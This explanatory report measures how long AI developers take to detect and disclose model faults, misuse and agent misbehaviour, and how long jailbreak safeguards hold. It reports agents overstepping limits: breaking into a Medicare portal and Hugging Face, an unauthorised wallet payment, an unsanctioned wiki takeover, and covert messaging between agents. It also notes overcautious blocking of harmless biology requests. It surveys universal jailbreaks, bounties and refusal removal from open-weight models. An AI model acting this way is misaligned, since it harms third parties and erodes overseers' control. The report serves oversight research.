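A company with millions of users can collect 33,000 ratings quickly, but that many ratings would reveal the small fault only if the usual rate of bad ratings stays at exactly 5%. If the rate drifts between 4.5% and 5.5% from week to week as users and tasks change, a rise of 0.36 points cannot be told apart from the drift, however many ratings the company collects. Separating the ratings by server does help, because the share of bad ratings on the misconfigured servers would be 50%, which a few dozen ratings would show.

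After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems that serve real users. In spring 2026 it nevertheless had another long run of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three separate causes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, because users had complained of long waits. It reversed the change on 7 April.
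- On 26 March a bug began discarding the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April a new instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

All three changes were in the product around the model. They did not affect the weights or the API, so checks of the API alone would not have found them.

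The first change was a trade-off that Anthropic had explained to users in the product. Users started complaining soon after the change, so Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. The company took 34 days to conclude that it had chosen the wrong default.

The second fault was harder to find. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Engineers trying to reproduce it also missed it at first because of unrelated experiments, and finding the root cause took more than a week. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.

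The third fault came from an instruction that had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction. The fault lasted only four days, probably because people were already looking for problems.

Anthropic published its account on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. Fortune (2026) reports that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident as well as a detailed explanation weeks later. That seems right, particularly for people who were shipping code written with the tool in the meantime. Anthropic could have said in March that it was investigating, even before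 it knew the cause.

### The intervals compared

The table counts days from the start of the change that caused each fault, using the developer's date where there is one. The figures are accurate to within about a day. For example, Anthropic's status log and its postmortem give start dates one day apart for one of the 2025 bugs.

| Fault | Day 0 | First clear signal | Developer recognises a fault | First correction | Published review |
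|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostile replies | 7 February 2023 | Within 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Within 3 | 3 | 3 | 5, then a fuller one on day 8 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 5 |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 24 | 27–30 | 30 | 43 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Mixed with other complaints | By 8 | 8 | 23 |
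| Grok's sexualised images | 29 December 2025 | 2 | By 11 | 11, with more on day 16 | Ofcom investigation still open on day 289 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Soon after the change | 34 | 34 | 50 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Mixed with other complaints | By 15 | 15 | 28 |
| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | Mixed with other complaints | By 4 | 4 | 7 |

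The faults that were noticed fastest were easy for users to demonstrate. Anyone using the April 2025 version of GPT-4o could describe a bad idea, receive extravagant praise and post a screenshot, and thousands of others could then try the same thing. Grok's replies were already public. In both cases, many people could compare nearly the same evidence within hours, and the developer didn't need a statistical test to see that users were right.

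Most users could not reliably demonstrate Claude's bugs to others. A programmer who got a poor answer could not tell whether the tool had broken, the task was unusually hard or the prompt was bad, and another user might get a good answer to the same request. Individual reports therefore looked like the complaints that every popular model gets, and the developer's usual measurements supported that interpretation.

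How quickly the developer corrected a fault had little to do with its severity. GPT-4o's flattery lasted a few days, whereas X's image feature stayed open to everybody for 11 days, although individual examples made its harm to the people in the photos obvious. OpenAI accepted that its new version was bad and had an earlier one ready. X was slower to accept that it should restrict a popular feature.

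The change that causes a fault often comes long after the model's release. A review of GPT-4o in its first month, May or June 2024, could not have found the sycophancy that appeared in April 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, more than two months before the first routing bug. Reviews scheduled only around a new model's release will miss such faults, so the schedule has to restart after every substantial change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the systems that run it.

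### Clean reviews and missing cases

Complaints that a model has become worse are not always caused by a fault. In August 2024, users said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread issue and that the company had not changed the model or the systems serving it. In a similar dispute over GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI denied making major changes, and many people attributed the complaints to changing expectations, according to The Decoder. Once the excitement of a new model wears off, users notice flaws that were there from the beginning.

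Anthropic's later incidents make that 2024 result slightly less reassuring. In 2025 and again in 2026, the company's first checks also failed to reproduce the problems users described, and the users turned out to be right. Albert's statement that nothing had changed is stronger evidence than evaluations that found no problem, provided someone had checked the whole product. That condition matters because a change to Claude Code's instructions in 2026 could have made it worse without any change to the model or its servers.

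A 2026 OpenAI study compared forecasts for GPT-5.4 with real traffic from days 7 to 21 after release. The largest forecasting error was for a fault in which the model used a browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search. This happened in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, which deserves a correction but is not an emergency. The study measured kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew to look for, so it is weaker evidence about faults that nobody had thought of.

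The table includes only faults that somebody found and considered worth writing about. Reviews that find nothing rarely become news, and companies have little reason to publish them, so the cases show how long some faults took to find but not how often an early review finds a serious one.

That selection makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose developers introduce 100 faults on the same day. People find half of them after an average of five days and the other half after an average of 400, with waiting times in each half following an exponential distribution. A list of the known faults made 60 days later will include all 50 fast ones but only about seven slow ones. Half the faults on that list will have taken about four days or less to find, while the average wait for all 100 is about 200 days.

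Press coverage probably makes the bias worse. Antisemitic posts and absurd flattery make good stories, and reporters can check them without access to company data. Reporters have a much harder time covering a fraudster's successful use of a model, or a slightly higher rate of wrong dosage advice across thousands of private conversations. The short intervals in the table are good evidence that a company can find and correct an obvious fault within a week, but they don't show that a model with no scandal in its first month has no serious faults.

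## Which incidents came to light only after months?

The victims of misuse may never learn that a model was involved, and when an agent misbehaves inside a developer's own test systems, there may be no outside user to notice. In both cases the best evidence is in the developer's logs, so a problem stays hidden until somebody at the company searches them well enough. It can stay secret for longer if the company is slow to disclose it.

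### Misuse of Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the tool against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company spent the next ten days establishing the extent of the operation, while banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November.

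The disclosure lag was therefore at most about ten days for the organisations Anthropic notified, and about 59 days for the public. The detection lag cannot be calculated from Anthropic's announcement, which does not date the first attack. The announcement also gives no specific reason why Anthropic published it seven weeks after the investigation ended, although other companies could have used the warning during that time.

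Later cases took longer to become public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) says the report came out on 10 September. The public therefore learned of the August cases within six weeks, but of the December cases only after more than eight months. Much of that delay comes from publishing in batches. The previous threat report appeared in November 2025, and if cases arise evenly over the ten months between reports, the average delay is five months. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, so they may have known much earlier.

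All these cases involved released models. The misusers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is only weakly reassuring about Fable 5, because it was public for only about two months of the period.

A scheduled review can interrupt an operation only while the operation is running. If reviews are 28 days apart and an operation starts at a random moment, the chance that a review falls during it is the operation's length divided by 28 days. One attacker in the September 2026 report used a stolen access key for about three weeks, which gives a 75% chance. Another went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, which gives a 0.4% chance. A later review could still find the traces and lead to a warning for the victim, but it couldn't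 prevent the theft.

Continuous monitoring has to catch most misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts, or about two a day, for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It identified them through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI started to publish its agents' misbehaviour systematically only after outsiders had published a case. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective used the edit history of a German wiki for software developers to describe roughly 17,000 posts on the site. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* dates the start of the activity to mid-May and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI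 had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because the episode resembled others the company had already shared.

Having seen a behaviour before is a poor reason not to report it again, because leaving out repeat cases makes the behaviour look rarer than it is. The people who run a website would presumably also like to know if an AI model is posting on it.

On 16 September OpenAI published six incidents and a new disclosure procedure, and by mid-October the list had grown to 19. Most of the incidents took place in May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September.

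In one of the four, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, 67 to 96 days later, and disclosed it in the week of 12 October, after another 12 to 45 days.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, once in October 2025 and again in January 2026. The public learned of the October upload more than ten months later.

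The most recent case on the list happened on 6 October and was public within ten days. By then OpenAI had extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Better monitoring may well explain why this case came to light sooner. But the list was published in October, so it could not include an October incident that took three months to find, and one quick case is weak evidence that detection has become faster. The models may have misbehaved more in May and June, where cases cluster, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly.

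### Released and internal models

Most of what is known about these cases concerns models that the public could not use at the time. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI said that the six cases it published in September arose during training or evaluation. One involved an unreleased version of Astra. Forlini's (2026) *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* reports that another came from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released. Of the four cases added in October, the wallet payment involved a model related to the released Sol. In another, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.

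Such cases can't show how many weeks after release a review becomes informative, because they happened before release. They also don't give a failure rate for public use, since OpenAI ran some of the tests with weaker safeguards than customers face. The same caution applies to a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which identified 19 events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says the institute had switched off the model's filters for cyber requests.

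The internal cases do show how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed even in records that a developer fully controls. Anthropic's engineers had less access than that when they investigated Claude's bugs in 2025, because of privacy rules. However, paying customers complain about problems, which gives developers a warning they don't get from test systems.

Training and test records also remain relevant after release. OpenAI discovered the wallet payment after customers had been using GPT-5.6 Sol for at least about two months. A July review of Sol that looked only at customer traffic would have missed the payment, which was evidence of how a closely related model behaves when a task is difficult and it has access to money.

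### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

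- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- On the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
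- On 15 September they confirmed that the vulnerability was real.
- On 19 September, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it.

OpenAI found the breach at most 54 days after it happened, and the agency was told at least 29 days after that. The exact figures are uncertain because OpenAI may have found the breach somewhat before 12 August. The news reached the prime minister's office 92 days after the breach.

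Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The dates support his criticism, although nine of the 92 days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. That makes the breach less serious, but for at least 29 days OpenAI knew about a security hole that the agency could not fix because nobody had told it. It was also strange for OpenAI to report a breach by its own agent through a public tip-off inbox.

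### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. An internal alert led OpenAI staff to the agents on 19 July, and they linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

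OpenAI therefore took eight or nine days to detect the incident and only one more to disclose it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who similarly said that OpenAI noticed only when the threat was over and the FBI already knew. OpenAI deserves some credit for telling Hugging Face within a day, but by then it could hardly have kept the matter quiet.

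The first warnings came much earlier. Agents that should have worked separately began leaving each other messages on 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff fixed the faults they found, and the tests restarted two days later. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' messages, and the attack on Hugging Face began within four days of the restart.

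OpenAI held an incident review before the attack, but it missed the most important fact, which another team at the company had known for about five weeks. Even if the review had been held earlier, the reviewers would still have needed to ask other teams whether they had seen anything odd.

### What the outside investigators needed

OpenAI then let two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they could and could not see. The visit was originally planned for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to provide a more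 complete set.

Their logs eventually included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. The investigators estimate that the logs covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed the sequence and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A developer that records these times from the start would save its reviewers a lot of work.

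Access to the model was more limited. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the internal research model behind most of the attack and had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. Logs can show what an agent did and what it wrote about its reasons, but to test an explanation, reviewers need to change the task or the instructions and rerun the model. METR has since called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

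The team had at most 18 person-days on site, far too little to read all 1,300 transcripts. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, and took no other payment. The agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early figure. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on Sol, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. They also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

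OpenAI also chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May messages, and it could redact any non-public information. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

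The result is fairly good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI took so long to notice, because the company's detection and response were outside the scope. Anyone designing a review schedule would want that second question answered first. A pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 came closer to answering it. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee, without waiting for an incident, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

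### Reasons for waiting

Developers give several reasons for their delays. In its account of the espionage campaign, Anthropic emphasises the need to map the operation, notify victims and work with the authorities. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had no systematic approach. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that its security controls had been insufficient and that the models had advanced faster than expected. OpenAI also says that security, legal duties and responsible disclosure (giving the owner of a system time to repair a flaw before others learn of it) can delay when it publishes details.

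These are better reasons for withholding technical details from the public than for delaying notice to the affected organisation, because responsible disclosure depends on telling the owner promptly. The need to investigate is a better excuse for delay, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and finding one real breach among billions of runs takes care. Still, OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a short provisional warning in August and the evidence later. The new procedure allows for an initial notice before an investigation is complete.

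The procedure is voluntary, which worries critics. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events, and proposed expanding them. Companies also have an incentive not to search their old logs thoroughly, because doing so will give them more embarrassing cases to publish. METR had documented 44 incidents across several developers, but its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have failed to report, or even to catch, much more severe ones.

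### Earlier reviews or better monitoring?

The table shows the lags for the cases with usable dates, and a judgement on whether a scheduled review would have helped.

| Incident | Model | Detection lag | Disclosure lag | Would an earlier scheduled review have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code | Released | Start not given | Up to about 10 days to victims, 59 to the public | Probably not; monitoring found it |
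| Hugging Face attack | About 95% an internal model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | 8–9 days | 1 day | Only if it had brought together what different teams knew |
| Medicare portal | Internal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days to the agency | Yes, with a good enough monitor |
| Wallet payment | GPT-5.6 Sol family, in testing | 67–96 days | 12–45 days to the public | Yes, with a good enough monitor |

In the German wiki case, OpenAI needed a rule requiring it to tell someone. Reviews and monitoring would have made little difference once the company knew about the case.

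OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, which makes the breach the strongest argument for doing such searches regularly. If the company had started a search on 1 July and finished in two weeks, it could have known about the breach by mid-July, four weeks earlier than it did. If it had still taken 29 days to write to the agency, the email would have arrived in mid-August.

This assumes that a July search would have detected the breach. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the Hugging Face investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. The older monitor might have found nothing in the same records. Better monitoring therefore comes first for most of these cases, but a new monitor can also find old incidents if someone runs it on old logs. Developers should search their earlier records again whenever they improve their monitoring,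 without waiting for the next scheduled review.

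## How long do safeguards against misuse hold?

Searching old logs finds misuse that has already happened. To find weak safeguards before anyone exploits them, testers try to break them and record how long it takes. Published times range from ten minutes to thousands of hours, partly because the tests measure different things.

### One harmful answer or a reliable method

Tricking a model into one forbidden answer is usually much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently produces accurate, harmful information. Davies leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute that attacks models from most of the leading developers.

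Serious misuse tends to take many steps, so one harmful answer is rarely enough. If a filter blocks 5% of harmful requests at random, a user will get any single answer 95% of the time but will get 100 in a row only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because it makes the filter's mistakes no longer random, so a method that works for one request will probably work for the next.

In a test of this kind, reported in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tried the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search on cybersecurity tasks that could involve hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded in 10% of the tasks, and after OpenAI added further protections it succeeded in none.

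How long safeguards hold also depends on the subject of the request. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A model's response to one kind of harmful request is therefore poor evidence about its defences against another. For example, a screenshot of a model being offensive is poor evidence about its defences against weapons requests.

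### Expert hours

The best series of measurements comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems that developers released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the older system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the newer system's. Two OpenAI system cards report the institute's results for 2026.

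| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

The fortyfold rise between the first two systems is real progress. The 2026 results do not continue it, but they concern cybersecurity, a different subject that is harder to defend because so many legitimate requests resemble attacks. The institute also had unusual help with GPT-5.6, since it could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and could immediately see how the filters had classified each attempt. Outside attackers would have needed longer.

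The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It attributes improvements in safeguards mainly to developers' investment in defences, because more capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Robustness also varies widely between providers. Davies reports that some recent models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable model has better safeguards.

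Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But if an expert's method leaks, a novice only has to copy it.

### The same hours in calendar time

How many days a safeguard lasts depends on how many people attack it. Suppose every hour of skilled work has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, and a success takes *M* hours on average. The chance that somebody has succeeded after *H* hours of combined work is

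1 − exp(−H/M)

This is the formula for rare failures, with hours of attack in place of conversations. If *M* is 1,000 hours, one person working 40 hours a week will need 25 weeks on average. Three hundred people each working ten hours a week will need a little over two days.

Anthropic tried something close to the second case in February 2025. It put a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online with its new "constitutional classifiers", filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the aim was to test the filters against universal jailbreaks. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels of the challenge with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a single jailbreak.

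The challenge ran from 3 to 10 February, and HackerOne counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. The filters therefore withstood a universal jailbreak for at most eight days. If each interaction took between half a minute and a minute, the participants spent roughly 2,500 to 5,000 hours in total.

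That is far more than the seven hours the institute's expert needed for a different system, but the two figures are compatible. The total includes the hours of all 339 people, most of whom won nothing, and a specialist who has broken many earlier models makes much more progress in an hour.

A later version of Anthropic's defences did better. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Security* (9 January 2026) reports that testers had spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3 in 1,700 hours, or about one jailbreak per 570 hours. At that rate, 100 equally skilled attackers working ten hours a week would find one in about four days on average. The result is therefore more reassuring about lone attackers than about a large, organised group.

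*M* can also fall suddenly. On 17 February 2026, 39 days after that report, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique may or may not have beaten the system in Anthropic's test, but 1,700 hours of work with older methods could not have measured that system's resistance to it.

### Bounties and automated attackers

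After the public challenge, Anthropic moved to paid programmes for invited researchers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a system that the company had not yet released. By May 2025 Anthropic was also paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

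In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it could do so by January 2027. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, three months early.

The comparison used bounties that Anthropic ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Eight questions and three generations of classifiers made 24 pairs. For each pair, Anthropic compared the automated system's result with the best human submission. The automated system did better in 23 pairs and tied in one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

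This is strong evidence that, at least for these questions, a developer no longer has to wait months to learn what bounty hunters would find. The difference in speed is harder to interpret because the weeks and months are calendar time rather than hours worked. Bounty hunters may work only in the evenings, while an automated system can run many attempts in parallel all night. To compare effort fairly, we would need the participants' working hours and the system's computing costs. Anthropic has published neither, though it plans a fuller account.

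The result also shows only that the attack beat the best human submission. It does not establish how much dangerous information either attack obtained, or how long the classifiers would withstand a competent state programme. Anthropic judged its own test. I expect an outside reviewer would reach much the same verdict on a score of 23 to nil, but the choice of questions and the scoring matter a great deal.

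For GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to 80 years on one A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and the UK institute's experts still found some in every round of testing. Some of those rounds may have come before OpenAI finished strengthening the system, and the experts had inside information that bounty hunters lack. Still, an automated search can outperform a crowd on biology questions and yet miss jailbreaks that a specialist team finds in cybersecurity.

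### From discovery to patch

Developers seldom publish both when someone bypassed a released model's safeguards and when they fixed the problem. Claude Fable 5 is an exception. Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards within three days of its release, and the repaired model became available again 19 to 22 days after the discovery. That interval includes Anthropic's talks with officials.

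For GPT-5.6, OpenAI did most of this work before the broad launch on 9 July. Four private testing organisations had access from 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, so no repair took longer than 36 days. OpenAI also reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks the UK institute had reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute's six-hour jailbreak, which had worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, but nobody outside the company confirmed that the update worked. The institute could not check the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem. However, OpenAI's other outside testers found that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from their own campaigns.

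A patch that stops nearly all attempts can also still fail against a patient attacker. If a patch stopped 99% of attempts, roughly what Anthropic reports for Fable 5's new classifier, and attempts were independent, an attacker who needed only one answer would have a 95% chance of getting it within 300 attempts. Account monitoring has to stop that person well before the 300th attempt, so a review should test the monitoring as well as the patch.

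### Open-weight models

The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the trained refusals from a model with downloadable weights. An attacker needs neither a clever prompt nor anyone's permission to do this, so a developer should assume that versions without safeguards will circulate within days of release.

Testing whether an open-weight model refuses harmful requests is therefore of limited use, however early it is done. Testers learn more if they remove the refusals before release and measure what the model can then do. The institute sees early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, but it is still unclear how precise or effective this is. If it works, it is one of the few protections that could still hold after someone downloads the model.

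Reviewing an open-weight model after its release cannot restore safeguards to copies already in circulation, but it can help developers of closed models estimate how long their own safeguards will matter. In late 2025, the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in ability. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after six months, an attacker can then use the open model instead of jailbreaking the closed one.

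The institute calls the time in between, when defenders can prepare, an "adaptation buffer". Safeguards on a closed model are most valuable in that period, so a weakness found in the second week matters much more than the same weakness found in the tenth month.

### Do continuous tests replace dated reviews?

A review in week four may seem pointless if a company already pays for jailbreaks all year and runs automated attacks every night. Official advice also leans towards continuous work. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, recommends moving from attempting perfect prevention towards continuous attack testing, regular updates and resilience.

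The objection is valid for jailbreak searches. A quarterly search would be a poor substitute for a nightly one, and a scheduled review does not need to repeat work that an automated system has already done.

But a continuous programme covers only the kinds of misuse that someone has chosen to include. Anthropic's biological weapons bounties were running in June 2026 when the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. When the model returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in it. A scheduled review gives someone the task of identifying kinds of misuse that nobody is testing for.

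Continuous testing also leads to repeated repairs, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A team can fix every reported jailbreak within a week and never ask why it keeps receiving new ones. At some point someone has to consider restricting the model, and that person needs a full record of how many universal jailbreaks testers found, how much effort each took, and whether that effort is rising. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to keep adapting its defences but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

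Anthropic runs bounties and automated attacks, and it also published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period from its February report to 15 July. An outside check at the time of such a report is also useful, because a busy team can easily leave a repair unverified, like the one for GPT-5.5.

### When to test again

Experts often need only hours to find a universal jailbreak, so waiting several weeks after release to run the first serious test has almost no benefit. Testers should do most of that test before release, then repeat the most important attacks on the version customers are using in the first days after release, because a configuration error can make the earlier results irrelevant.

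After that, the publication of a new class of attack is a better guide to when safeguards weaken than the calendar, and it should trigger a new test within days. This is realistic for a large developer, since Anthropic's automated system needed at most 48 hours for its comparison. A developer should test just as quickly when it replaces its filters or offers a new form of access, such as letting customers train the model further. Anthropic's bounties covered three generations of classifiers in under five months, and a good result for one generation may not hold for the next.

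Older models need these tests as well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which protects customers who move to the new model. Customers who stay on an older model need that model tested against the newest attacks. OpenAI reports that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%, so Sol fails to refuse almost five times as often before any filters intervene.

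How long to keep testing an old model depends on how much it could still help an attacker. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, published when Fable 5 returned, rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects it.

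Publishing a jailbreak method raises the rating because more people can find it, while improvements in other tools lower the rating. A developer can reasonably stop retesting an old model once freely available tools can do everything a jailbroken copy could. Until then, each new class of attack is a reason to test every model the developer still sells.

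## How long does it take to learn what a released model can do?

To know whether free tools can match a jailbroken copy of its model, a developer first has to know what the model can do. Tests before release often underestimate its abilities, because a model that fails a task with the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers tried might succeed with others.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026, takes account of this. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on the abilities that may emerge when people use or misuse the model. In symbols, let *S(m)* be the model's score with elicitation method *m*. Testers who have tried *k* methods know only

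measured ability = max(S(m₁), S(m₂), …, S(mₖ))

Trying another method can raise this maximum but never lower it.

Luck can still make the measured score too high. Suppose ten methods all have a true success rate of 50%, and testers try each on a different set of 100 tasks. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average, so testers should rerun the winning method on fresh tasks before they report its score. The bound also applies only to the test. A model that repairs tidy programming exercises may do worse on a company's old, undocumented code, so the test can overstate the model's practical value.

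As a safety margin, OpenAI has treated models as having reached a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is sensible when only a lower bound on a model's capability is known, but it can mean blocking harmless requests for weeks, as Anthropic did with biology questions to Fable 5.

### How long outside testers get
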